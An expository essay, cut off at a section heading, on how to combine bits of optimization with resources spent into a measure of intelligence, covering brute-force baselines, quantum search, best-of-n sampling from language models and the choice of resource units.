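# How to combine optimization achieved with resources spent in a measure of intelligence

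## What is being combined, and why raw optimization is not enough

Optimization, in the theory of intelligent agents, means steering events toward outcomes that stand high in some order of preference. A chess program steers a game toward positions in which it wins, an engineer steers a pile of parts toward a working car, and natural selection steers populations toward organisms that leave more descendants. Many definitions of intelligence build on this idea. For the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The inventor Ray Kurzweil adds a condition: the agent has to make the best use of limited resources, time included. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set the two definitions side by side in a blog post of October 2008, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*

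Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and Kurzweil's disagree when one system beats another only because it had more resources. Suppose a firm with ten thousand computers finds a slightly better delivery schedule than a rival with one laptop. The firm's system did better by Legg and Hutter's definition, but the laptop may have done better by Kurzweil's. Measuring intelligence in Kurzweil's sense requires two quantities, what the system achieved and what resources it used, and a rule for combining them. Changing the rule can reverse the ranking of two systems even if their results and resource use stay the same.

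### Counting optimization in bits

The achievement half has a widely used definition. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gave it in outline, and a fuller version followed six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a measure on outcomes, which is a rule that assigns a size to any set of them. Where the outcomes are finite in number, the measure can simply be a count. Take the outcome that the system actually reached, collect every outcome at least as good, and divide the size of that collection by the size of the whole space. This gives a fraction, p. The bits of optimization are the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction:

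B = log₂(1/p)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) includes a small example in which a system gets the second best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so p is 1/4 and B is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Each additional bit halves p, so the best outcome would score 3 bits. The worst would score 0, since all eight outcomes are at least as good.

If only one outcome in a million equals or beats a result, the result is worth about 20 bits, because the base-2 logarithm of a million is 19.93. A one-in-a-trillion result is worth about 40 bits. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because interesting targets usually make up far smaller fractions of the possible outcomes than these. Yudkowsky's example is a play as good as Shakespeare's, made by shuffling the letters in a book, which a trillion random shuffles would come nowhere near producing.

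The fraction p is also the probability that a random pick from the space does at least as well. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* generalizes this by replacing the plain count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Two bits then mean that an outcome at least this good had a one-in-four chance of happening by default.

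The score depends only on the order of outcomes, not on the distance between them. A commenter on *A universal score for optimizers* (2018), a post that proposes essentially the same logarithmic score, compared two agents with three options each. One agent can get 0, 0.9 or 1 and takes the 0.9; the other can get 0, 0.1 or 1 and takes the 0.1. Both took the middle option, so both earn log₂(3/2), about 0.58 bits, although the first came close to the maximum and the second close to the minimum. The score also depends on how the space of options is described, since merging several near-identical options into one changes p. Outside small, formal problems, nobody can calculate p exactly, as Yudkowsky conceded from the start, so the score serves as an ideal that rougher measurements approximate.

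### What the bits leave out

The formula has no term for resources used, and *A universal score for optimizers* lists independence from the agent's computing power among the properties of its score. This suits questions about what a powerful system might do to the world, where only its effects matter. But the score quickly fails as a measure of intelligence.

Tim Tyler wrote in a comment under Yudkowsky's first post that if a measure leaves out the number of evaluations, the time and the resources, "the 'best' algorithm is usually an exhaustive search". In the eight-outcome example, a program that checks all eight outcomes and keeps the best gets 3 bits, and no method can get more. Brute-force search tries candidates at random or in a fixed order and uses no structure in the problem. In any finite space, it gets the maximum score if it runs to the end, because checking every outcome is sure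 to find the best one. Even when it cannot finish, its score rises slowly with the number of trials (candidates generated and checked).

A participant in the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) thought that the outcome itself accounts for resources, because real systems have deadlines. An AI that faces destruction in a year and spends the year on an unfinished exhaustive search achieves nothing, so it scores nothing. The reply was that the limits still have to appear somewhere, since ten minutes of exhaustive search gets a different score from ten years of it. The two sides nearly agreed to score a complete system, with its code, hardware and power supply, rather than an abstract algorithm. This makes the score well defined, but it also makes the same code a stronger optimizer on a bigger machine, and a measure of intelligence is supposed to separate the code's contribution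 from the machine's.

Repetition alone also inflates the score in bits. *A universal score for optimizers* describes a game in which an agent names a number from 1 to 10 and receives that number as its payoff. Three of the ten choices (8, 9 and 10) pay at least 8, so for an agent that says 8, p is 3/10 and the score is 1.74 bits. If the agent plays twice and says 8 both times, it collects 16. Fifteen of the hundred possible pairs of answers add up to 16 or more, so the score rises to 2.74 bits. The agent has learned nothing between rounds, but its score keeps growing as the game goes on.

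If intelligence were measured as a rate of optimization, a faster clock alone would raise the score. Richard Kennaway made this point in a comment on MinibearRex, *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), a repost of Yudkowsky's essay, after asking whether an agent's power should be measured in bits per second instead of a fixed number of bits. He noted that a desk calculator that runs a billion times faster is no more intelligent than before. For example, a calculator that adds two ten-digit numbers picks the one right answer out of about twenty billion, which is about 34 bits of optimization. At one sum per second it scores 34 bits per second. Running a billion times faster, it scores 34 billion bits per second, although it can still only add.

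Shane Legg raised a different objection, which counting resources does not answer. He wrote in reply to Yudkowsky that a tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find if the space is smooth and slopes toward the optimum. Phil Goetz gave the example of finding the point closest to the origin. Adding dimensions makes the target ever smaller relative to the space, but the problem gets no harder. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compared two tasks that each involve writing ten million binary digits. If the digits only have to be all the same, two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. If they have to form a music file that sounds nice, many more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though it takes far more skill.

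Yudkowsky replied to Legg that people were confusing three separate things: how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization went into solving it, and how much intelligence the solver used. The digit problem feels easy because a human sees the short program for it without noticeable effort. Somebody who could only submit random strings and hear "right" or "wrong" would find it nearly impossible. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it implies that bits alone do not measure intelligence. Since the short program for identical digits also takes very little computation to run, subtracting or dividing by the computation used would still leave the problem with too high a score. Comparisons between systems are much safer when both work on the same task, with the same space of outcomes and the same preferences.

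### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky never meant raw bits to stand for intelligence. His slogan for intelligence was "efficient cross-domain optimization", in which "cross-domain" refers to the range of tasks a system can handle and "efficient" to the resources it uses. He explained the efficiency part in September 2008, in the post that introduced the bits. A senior AI researcher had once suggested to him that a system's intelligence might be measured by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded Yudkowsky of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers should count lines of code as spent, not produced. Memory and processing power likewise count as resources spent, so Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization power as before and dividing it by the resources used.

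One commenter objected that if intelligence were defined as the ability to shape the world, a man would become less intelligent the moment he lost his limbs. Yudkowsky answered that the man would become less powerful, not less intelligent, and that if he could still get his way without limbs, he must be very intelligent. Judging results against the resources used also explains why Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards. No engineer can yet build a butterfly, but evolution needed billions of years and whole ecosystems of trial and error to produce one.

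The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources made little sense, and proposed studying how output varies with each input instead. Yudkowsky largely conceded the point about six weeks after the original proposal, calling division "a very naive method, rather tacked-on by comparison". He gave a counterexample in which one mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer), and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same for both, but an 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller than a 40-bit one, and the second mind hit it with only twice the arithmetic. Yudkowsky thought the second mind was probably better designed.

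He still required that resources count somehow, because otherwise natural selection would look as intelligent as human engineers. He argued that engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would make products overwhelmingly superior to biology. On his account, the comparison gives an ordering in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. The ordering is partial because it doesn't settle how to rank a system that does better but also spends more. He wrote that the phrase about dividing was mainly a qualitative way of saying "pay attention to resources used".

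*What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, adopted "optimization power divided by resources used" as a working definition. It argued that if two agents are equally able to get what they want and one needs far more resources, the one that needs fewer seems to be optimizing more intelligently. That is a good reason to count resources, but any rule that penalizes resource use will rank those two agents correctly. Ranking agents is harder when they differ in both results and resources used. In a footnote, MIRI called its definition vague and suggested "a penalty for resource use" as one step toward precision, without specifying the penalty.

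### The candidate rules and the tests they face

B is the number of bits of optimization, R is the resources spent, and N is the number of trials those resources would allow. B(R) is the number of bits a system achieves with resources R. The last column of the table shows each rule applied to Yudkowsky's two minds, on the crude assumption that each trial takes one floating-point operation.

| Rule | Formula | What it reports | 40 bits from 1 trillion; 80 bits from 2 trillion |
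|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio (bits per unit of resource) | B / R | Average yield of each unit spent | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for both |
| Log quotient | B / log₂ R | Bits for each doubling that it takes to build the budget up from one unit | 1.00; 1.96 |
| Surplus bits | B − log₂ N | Bits beyond what the same number of trials suggests | 0.14; 39.14 |
| Bits per doubling | B(2R) − B(R) | Gain from doubling the budget | Needs each mind's result at a second budget |
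| Performance–resource curve | B(R) for every R in a range | Results at all budgets, with no single score | Needs each mind's results at many budgets |

The logarithms in the middle of the table put the resources spent on the same scale as the optimization achieved. Optimization is measured in bits, which are already a logarithm of a number of tries, since a one-in-a-million result takes about a million random attempts. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), which develops a theory of tests for humans, animals and machines, provides a precedent. It defines the difficulty of a task as the logarithm of the computational steps needed to find the best policy, including the steps spent trying out and verifying policies that fail.

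The discussions of 2008 and 2012 suggest three tests for choosing among these rules. First, a good rule should order systems sensibly across very different scales of resource use. These range from a pocket calculator's handful of operations to evolution's 10^44 experiments, and a rule that works for two similar programs may fail badly when comparing a thermostat with a research laboratory. Second, the rule should rank human engineers above natural selection. Third, it should not rank a trivial device first because it uses almost no resources, or a supercomputer first because it is large.

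The ranking of systems should also stay the same when the units change. The choice between seconds and hours, or joules and kilowatt-hours, is a convention, and switching multiplies every system's R by the same constant. The scores may change, but if system A outranks system B when time is measured in seconds, it should still do so when time is measured in hours.

Finally, running brute force for longer should not earn a better score. A random search will reach a better result after a thousand hours than after one, which raises its score in raw bits. The method hasn't changed, so the score should be the same, or nearly so. Kennaway's calculator is the hardware version of this test. To apply the test to any of the rules, we first need to know how many bits to expect from a brute-force search with a given number of trials.

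## Set the zero point: what brute-force search achieves with the same effort

Suppose a program picks N outcomes at random from a very large space, in which no two are equally good, and keeps the best. When N is 1, the pick is equally likely to land at any rank, so the fraction p of outcomes at least as good as it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The pick scores log2(1/p) bits, so it scores more than 1 bit half the time, more than 2 bits a quarter of the time, and more than b bits with probability 2^−b.

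The best of N picks scores b bits or less only when every one of the picks does. Each pick does so with probability 1 − 2^−b, and the picks are independent, so the probability for all N together is (1 − 2^−b)^N. The average score is the sum, over all values of b, of the probability that the score exceeds b:

E[B] = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − 2^−b)^N] db

Substituting v = 1 − 2^−b turns this into

E[B] = (1/ln 2) ∫₀¹ (1 − v^N)/(1 − v) dv

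The fraction under the second integral equals 1 + v + v² + … + v^(N−1). Its terms integrate to 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/N, which sum to the harmonic number H_N, so the best of N random picks earns H_N / ln 2 bits on average. For large N, H_N is close to ln N + 0.577, which makes the average about log₂ N + 0.83. Brute force therefore gains about one bit each time the number of tries doubles. After N tries, the best result is roughly in the top 1/N of the space, and hitting a target half that size takes twice as many tries.

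| Trials N | log₂ N | Average bits of the best | Extra bits from doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.16 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 5 | 5.86 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10.83 | 1.00 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 20 | 20.83 | 1.00 |

A single random pick, with no optimization behind it, scores 1.44 bits on average. Zero is the score of the worst outcome in the space, and a random pick usually does better than that. The median pick scores 1 bit, and rare lucky picks raise the average. An agent that reliably scores zero is optimizing strongly for the outcomes it likes least.

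Surplus bits are the bits achieved minus log₂ N. Subtracting log₂ N is simpler than subtracting the brute-force average, H_N / ln 2, but it gives brute force an average score of 0.83 instead of 0. The difference matters only for scores near zero. Yudkowsky's first mind got 40 bits from a trillion operations. If each operation is one trial, brute force would average 40.7 bits. Single runs of brute force vary around their average with a standard deviation of about 1.85 bits, so a gap of 0.7 is within the noise. Larger gaps quickly become hard to explain by luck, because the chance that brute force beats log₂ N by x bits is roughly 2^−x. The second mind got 80 bits from two trillion operations, and brute force would match that about once in 600 billion runs.

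### What a trial costs

People usually explain 20 bits of optimization as a result so good that it would take a million random tries to match. *How to measure optimisation power* questioned this explanation, asking "what exactly is meant by a million random tries?"

The number of trials N is the resource budget divided by the resources needed to generate and check one candidate. Adding up the miles in a delivery schedule takes a computer microseconds, while testing one drug candidate can take a laboratory months. If the estimate of resources per trial is off by a factor of a thousand, the baseline moves by about ten bits. On a single task, this error shifts every system's score by the same amount, so the differences between systems stay the same. In comparisons between tasks, the error can be larger than the differences the measure is meant to detect.

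Even for one task, the effort brute force takes is not fixed, because programmers can make it more efficient. Smith's *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)* (2006) gives the example of cracking a simple cipher by trying every key. The cipher scrambles a message in N steps, each taking about N operations and depending on one of the N bits of the key. The obvious program runs the whole cipher for each key, which takes about N² operations. A better program tries the keys in Gray code order, where each key differs from the last in a single bit. It stores the intermediate results and recomputes only those after the changed bit. This takes a small, constant number of steps on average, or about N operations per key. For a 56-bit key, the saving is a factor of roughly 56, or 5.8 bits, although the program still tries every key.

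Smith proved a similar result for searches over programs. Trying A programs for T steps each would naively take A × T steps. But if the programs are trees of operations without loops, a search can generate and run all of them in a constant average number of steps per program. It does this by changing only a small part of the tree each time and reusing the rest. Smith found no such shortcut for programs with loops.

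His other trick for the cipher, a "meet in the middle" attack, runs the cipher backwards from the scrambled message and stores the results, then runs it forwards from the original and looks for a match. With a table of 2^25 entries, a 56-bit key leaves only 2^31 partial keys to try, which saves 25 bits of trials but uses more memory. It's hard to call this brute force, since it works only because the cipher can be split in the middle. But the Gray code also relies on the cipher's structure, if less heavily, since it needs a cipher in which changing one bit leaves most of the earlier work valid. The effort per trial is only really fixed when the searcher cannot look inside the checker at all and can only submit candidates and see the results. Computer scientists call such a checker an oracle or black box.

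### Repeats, ceilings and the choice of distribution

A random search may try the same candidate twice. If only one of M possible outcomes is acceptable, a search that never repeats a candidate finds it after about M/2 trials on average, while a search with repeats needs about M. Avoiding repeats therefore saves at most half the trials, or one bit, and makes almost no difference when the number of trials N is much smaller than M.

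In a small space, the formula gives too many bits, especially when the number of trials approaches the number of outcomes. In the eight-outcome example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, H_N / ln 2 gives 3.92 bits for eight trials, but the best possible outcome scores only 3. Eight trials without repeats always find that outcome, while eight with repeats miss it 34% of the time and average 2.59 bits. Even a single pick averages 1.09 bits, compared with the formula's 1.44. A program that finds the best outcome on its first attempt scores the same 3 bits as one that checks all eight, and they differ only in their budgets.

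The baseline also depends on the distribution the random guesses are drawn from. Guessing an eight-letter password takes 37.6 bits of optimization if the guesses are drawn from all possible eight-letter strings. If they are drawn from a list of the ten thousand most common passwords, and the password is on it, the same success counts as 13.3 bits. The difference of about 24 bits comes from knowledge about how people choose passwords, and the measurer has to decide whether to include that knowledge in the baseline or credit it to the attacker.

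Counting outcomes does not settle which distribution to use, because many spaces have no discrete outcomes to count, as a commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* pointed out. Suppose the task is to choose an electrical resistance between 1 and 1,000 ohms, and anything up to 10 ohms will do. Under a uniform distribution over ohms, the target covers about 0.9% of the range, so hitting it counts as 6.8 bits of optimization. Under a uniform distribution over the logarithm of the resistance, the target covers a third of the range, and hitting it counts as 1.6 bits.

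People tend to use themselves as the baseline. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky noted that a solution obvious to a human feels probable, so people give little credit for finding it, however hard it would be for a chimpanzee or a snail. He thought this was one reason people kept saying that AI had made no progress. Programs that fell short of the solutions a person sees without effort seemed to have achieved nothing.

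### Quantum search gains two bits per doubling

Even when a search can only query the checker as a black box, the rule of one bit per doubling holds only for ordinary computers. Zalka (1999), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, considered N items of which exactly one passes the test. An ordinary computer needs about N/2 queries to the checker on average, while Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, needs about (π/4)√N. For 2^40 items, roughly a trillion, that means 550 billion queries compared with 824,000.

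A quantum computer gives each of the N items an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of reading out that item at the end. All amplitudes start at 1/√N. Each round of the algorithm makes one query and raises the right item's amplitude by about 2/√N. The amplitude therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the probability of success grows with the square of that number. In random search, each query adds about 1/N to the probability of success, so that probability grows only in proportion to the number of queries.

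Doubling the queries T thus lets a quantum computer search a space four times as large, or two extra bits. Inverting Zalka's formula gives a reach of about 2 log₂ T + 0.70 bits. The algorithm also has to stop on time, because its probability of success starts to fall after (π/4)√N rounds.

Zalka proved that no quantum algorithm can beat Grover's success probability for any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N. He also proved that S quantum computers working in parallel cut the search time only by a factor of √S, which is no better than giving each machine its own share of the items. So doubling the running time adds two bits, while doubling the number of machines adds one. On ordinary computers, doubling either has the same effect. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) covers the easier task of finding only the block of the database that contains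 the item. That task has a faster algorithm than Grover's, but running it in parallel does not beat the known parallel schemes for Grover search.

If a measurer scored a quantum computer against ordinary trials, it would reach about 40.6 bits after a million queries, where the baseline gives 20.8. It would gain that lead of nearly 20 bits without using any knowledge of the problem. Kennaway's fast calculator raises the same difficulty, except that the quantum machine's lead widens as the budget grows. To keep the hardware out of the score, the measurer has to set the zero at the best blind search the machine can run. Zalka's proof makes that zero as definite for quantum computers as H_N / ln 2 is for ordinary ones.

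### Intelligence as improvement on brute force

*Efficiency Theory* (Yampolskiy, 2011) also measures intelligence against brute force, because brute force is the easiest method to invent and understand and, given enough time, solves hard problems exactly. It defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms more efficient than brute force, and general intelligence as the same ability across a variety of problems. An efficient algorithm shows intelligence in its own narrow domain. Yampolskiy's "normalized efficiency" is the ratio of the steps an algorithm takes, or the memory it uses, to what brute force would need. If an algorithm takes 2^10 steps where brute force takes 2^40, the ratio is 2^−30, a lead of 30 bits on a logarithmic scale. Yampolskiy also argued that intelligence has an upper limit if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved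 efficiently.

Smith had earlier required efficiency for a related reason. He imagined a machine that outputs random bits while a human supervisor discards everything except intelligent statements. The transcript would look clever, but producing the works of Shakespeare this way would take longer than the age of the universe. Any intelligence in the transcript comes from the supervisor's checking. A baseline that ignores the effort of checking would attribute that intelligence to the random bits.

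Yampolskiy saw that there are infinitely many versions of brute force, which differ greatly in speed. He proposed comparing against the most efficient version that considers every possible solution and no impossible ones. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing which solutions are possible, and ruling out the others in advance is often most of the work. The zero point also moves when someone finds a faster version of brute force. Smith's Gray code sped up exhaustive key search, so under Yampolskiy's rule it lowered the score of every existing method for cracking the ciphers it applies to, although the methods themselves had not changed. This does no harm when comparisons are made at one time against one agreed version of brute force.

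### Equal bits, unequal difficulty

An agreed baseline still doesn't measure how hard a task is for a searcher that isn't blind. A comment under *How to measure optimisation power* compared two tasks. In the first, the solver receives two numbers, x and z, and has to find the y for which x + y = z. In the second, called Boolean satisfiability, it receives a logical formula and has to find true-or-false values for the variables that make the whole formula true. A tester can give blind guessing the same odds in both, since a 40-bit number has one right value out of 2^40 and a formula with 40 variables can have exactly one satisfying assignment out of 2^40. Success then scores 40 bits on either task, but subtraction is trivial at any size, while nobody knows an efficient method for satisfiability in general. The commenter concluded that a definition ranking a desk calculator level with a machine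 that solves every such formula isn't very useful.

Subtracting the baseline makes this worse. Suppose the calculator needs 40 steps, a good satisfiability program needs a million, and brute force gets one trial per step. The calculator is then about 35 bits ahead of brute force and the satisfiability program about 20 bits ahead, so the easier task gets the higher score.

Yudkowsky's defence was that a problem is only ever easy for a particular searcher. On a smooth slope, natural selection moves in small steps, while a human engineer uses the slope's steepness and curvature to jump to the right place. He argued that neither shows the inherent easiness of the space, because there is "no absolute easiness, unless you talk about simple random selection". He took random selection as his base case because it is the only searcher that favours no particular way of looking at a problem. He then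 located the difficulty in finding an algorithm that searches the space well.

A blind baseline works for comparing systems on a single task. All the systems search the same space, so the baseline is the same for each, and any difference in their scores comes from the systems and their budgets. But random selection is neutral only relative to a chosen distribution, as the resistance example shows, and that choice can change a score by many bits.

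The defence fails across tasks, for a reason another commenter pointed out in a reply. Yudkowsky had assumed a checker that returns only "good" or "bad". If the checker returns a score instead, the identical-digits task becomes far easier than the song. For example, if the score counts how many digits match the first one, a program can flip the digits one at a time, keep each flip that raises the score, and finish in about ten million trials. Brute force with ten million trials gets about 24 bits, and this program gets 9,999,999. A beginner could write this program, and its lead comes almost entirely from the way the score is defined. A lead over random selection therefore depends on both the solver's skill and how much the problem's feedback helps the search.

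### Best-of-n sampling from language models

The most common brute-force search in AI today is best-of-n sampling from a language model. The model picks each word at random from a distribution it has learned, so it usually gives different answers when asked the same question twice. A program collects n answers, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The model's distribution replaces the uniform one, but the derivation of H_N / ln 2 still holds because it requires only independent picks and a very small probability for each outcome. The best of 1,024 answers scores 10.8 bits on average, measured against the answers the model would otherwise give.

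Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied a closely related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of best-of-n answers and the original model's. To compute it, take the ratio of each answer's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the original model, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the answers best-of-n gives. Earlier papers had treated the formula ln n − (n−1)/n, in units of the natural logarithm, as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. For n = 1,024 the bound is 8.6 bits, about two bits below the score of 10.8. The two quantities differ because the score counts everything at least as good as the chosen answer, while the divergence measures how far probability has shifted toward good answers. Both grow by about one bit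 each time n doubles.

The bound is close to the true value only when the model rarely repeats an answer. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. The divergence never exceeds 1 bit, however large n becomes, but the bound grows without limit. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) reports that independent samples from real models on mathematics and coding problems often fail in the same way, so gains flatten early. With a method that penalized redundant answers, gains continued up to 16 samples, the most tested.

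If each model is its own baseline, the scores can't be used to rank models. A solution counts as 1 bit for a strong model that solves the problem on half its attempts, but as about 10 bits for a weak model that solves it once in a thousand attempts. The score measures what the selection added and leaves out what the model already knew, so comparing two models requires a shared baseline.

Researchers usually report the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, rather than bits. On a single problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. With p = 0.1, 32 attempts all fail 3.4% of the time, and 64 attempts 0.12%. Averaged over a set of problems, though, failure often shrinks only as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer,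 Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a few problems with tiny p, which stay unsolved long after the others are solved. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, average failure would be exactly 1/(k+1), so doubling the attempts would only about halve it. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential pattern on individual problems using recorded attempts by the Pythia language models at 128 mathematics problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same power law from any distribution of difficulty that itself follows a power law near p = 0.

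Under the brute-force baseline, a problem that a model solves with probability p per attempt takes about 1/p attempts, or log₂(1/p) bits of search. So pass@k is roughly the share of problems that need fewer than log₂ k bits, and how it rises with k depends on the mix of problems as well as on the model.

It is risky to extend a success curve beyond the number of attempts actually run. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, used recorded data with 10,000 attempts per problem to work out what an evaluator with 16 attempts per problem could conclude about failure after 1,000. The possible answers differed by a factor of 1.5 in one of four test cases and by a factor of more than 2,600 in another. A problem with no success in 16 attempts may need a hundred attempts or a million, and 16 attempts give little evidence of which. Running more attempts per problem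 reduces this uncertainty, but adding more problems does not.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measures how much brute force can make up for a weaker model. On 100 tasks that require typing commands into a computer terminal, Tmax-9B, a small model, solved 55.1% in one attempt, and GLM-5.2, a much larger one, solved 72.8%. With 32 attempts each, they solved 84.0% and 92.0%. Five doublings of the small model's budget therefore took it past the large model's single attempt. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the same increase only brought it about level, at 61.8% against 62.3%.

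These figures assume that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Suvarna and colleagues tested this ability separately by having models choose the best of 32 attempts that another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had made at each of the 100 tasks. Choosing at random was right 42.0% of the time, and choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have been right 85.0% of the time. GLM-5.2 reached 64.6%, Tmax-9B 55.4% and Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own work, 54.2%. On one task from the harder set, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in only one of 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful.

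With a poor checker, extra trials can do harm. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models a checker that gives right answers a higher score on average but scatters the scores of wrong answers more widely. The higher average matters more in a small sample, but in a large one the highest score tends to belong to a wrong answer, and accuracy falls toward zero as the number of samples n grows. For bell-shaped scores, the wrong answers catch up at about n = exp(d²/2s²), where d is the gap between the averages and s is the gap between the standard deviations. With d = 1, that happens after about 7 samples if s = 0.5 and about 3,000 if s = 0.25. Even when right answers have the wider spread, the error shrinks as a power of n, not exponentially as it would with a perfect checker. The baseline of one bit per doubling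 therefore assumes a checker that makes no mistakes, and a system with a fallible checker can fall below it while doing the same search.

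## Decide which resources count and in what units

The budget that sets the baseline could be a number of operations, hours, joules, bytes of memory, examples or dollars. The choice matters a great deal when comparing systems that work differently, since one may use more memory to save time, or more data to save computation. It hardly matters for brute force on a single machine, where doubling the trials doubles the operations, hours, joules and electricity bill.

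### What each count includes and leaves out

Counting operations keeps clock speed out of the score. Kennaway's desk calculator takes the same number of steps per sum however fast it runs. But operations differ in size, and adding two 8-bit numbers may count the same as multiplying two 64-bit numbers. Counts of arithmetic also tend to omit fetching numbers from memory, which on ordinary processors often takes more time and energy than the arithmetic.

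Elapsed time matters when there is a deadline, but it doesn't measure how much work was done in parallel. By Yudkowsky's figures, natural selection involved about 8 × 10^26 experiments every second. Counting machine-hours accounts for parallel work on ordinary computers, but it fails for Grover search, where two quantum computers running for one hour achieve less than one running for two hours.

Memory can replace operations. The meet-in-the-middle attack on a cipher, for example, needs fewer trials because it stores a table, which would be missed if only trials were counted. Memory is also reusable, so memory use depends on how much a system occupies and for how long.

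Data can replace a large amount of computation. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026) describes a satisfiability problem with 100 true-or-false variables, where the solutions form a regular pattern of 2^10 points among the 2^100 possible assignments. A solver that knows the pattern only has to list those 2^10 points, while one that doesn't has to try all 2^100. Eleven independent example solutions, or 1,100 bits, are enough to determine the whole pattern. Measured by operations alone, the solver that knows the pattern is 2^90 times as efficient, but this measure leaves out the examples that revealed the pattern.

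Measuring resources in money covers everything with a price, including hardware, electricity and wages. But when chips get cheaper, a program's score will rise even if the program hasn't changed.

Energy is a useful unit because it applies to both brains and computers. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, put the human brain's consumption at about 20 watts. They also estimate that the arithmetic for training a Pythia language model with a billion parameters took 7.3 billion joules, enough to run a brain for about eleven and a half years. This comparison depends heavily on what each figure includes. The body that keeps the brain alive uses about 100 watts, and the estimate for Pythia leaves out cooling.

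### Where the system ends

If the system is the algorithm alone, the only resources that count are operations, memory and data, and a program gets the same score on every machine. This is the right choice for comparing two pieces of code.

Time and energy also count if the system includes the hardware. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) defines a system this way and considers one image-recognition network running on three kinds of chip: an ordinary processor, a graphics processor, and a neuromorphic chip, which updates only the parts that are active. The network gives the same answers on all three, but Perrier expects the neuromorphic chip to use the least energy and the ordinary processor the most. This comparison helps someone choose a machine but gives no information about the network's design.

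The widest boundary includes the people and organizations around the machine. Smith's supervisor is inside it because he filters the random bits, and so are a company's staff if they pick the good answers from a language model's output.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) proposes a strict rule for which resources count. A computation is "self-contained" if everything it uses lies inside the region of space and time it occupies, which rules out power cords and internet queries. A program that uses a search engine would have to include the search engine to be self-contained.

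Leaving blank memory out of the resource count can ruin a measure, as Takahashi and Hayashi show. Suppose an agent wants to record n bits of information about its surroundings and has n memory cells, all set to 0. It flips each cell whose matching bit in the surroundings is 1, which leaves a perfect copy in memory. Repeating the same flips would restore the blank cells, so the process is reversible and can, in principle, give off arbitrarily little heat. The number of bits learned per joule then has no upper limit. But the agent has used up its blank cells, and wiping them for reuse takes energy. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore require the measurement boundary to include preparing the memory, and recommend measuring energy at the widest practical point, such as the wall plug, with cooling included.

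### Prices and opportunity costs

A single score needs a rate for converting each resource into the others. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky pointed out that dividing by resources assumes they are fungible, meaning that any unit can replace any other. Computing cycles and memory are fungible, but knowledge usually isn't. If a writer draws on a thousand unique memories to write one essay, there is no obvious way to measure the resources used.

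Economists use market prices to convert unlike goods into one another. Yudkowsky objected that this "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds". A society with stupid hedge funds will get stupid prices. Prices are especially unhelpful for judging how smart a human economy is, because that economy sets the prices, and a more capable one might value the same inputs differently.

A system's own choices don't settle the exchange rate between resources either. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed that a well-designed AI should balance its resources so that moving a little computing power from one task to another gains nothing. Such an AI would trade one resource for another at a consistent rate. But if an observer sees a mind give up two units of processing for one unit of memory, a unit of memory may be worth twice as much, or the mind may be bad at using processors.

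A commenter on the same post offered a definition that doesn't depend on markets. Something is a resource if it can serve several goals and spending it on one makes it unavailable for the others, which economists call an opportunity cost. Whether something counts as a resource therefore depends on the goal. The commenter also argued that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals, because an agent pursuing everything it ultimately values has nothing left to save its resources for.

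This is right about the agent, but the person measuring it usually has other uses for the resources. A chess program whose only goal is to win loses nothing by using all the time and electricity it is allowed, but its owner could have run something else on the same computer, so the relevant opportunity cost is the owner's.

### Units from physics

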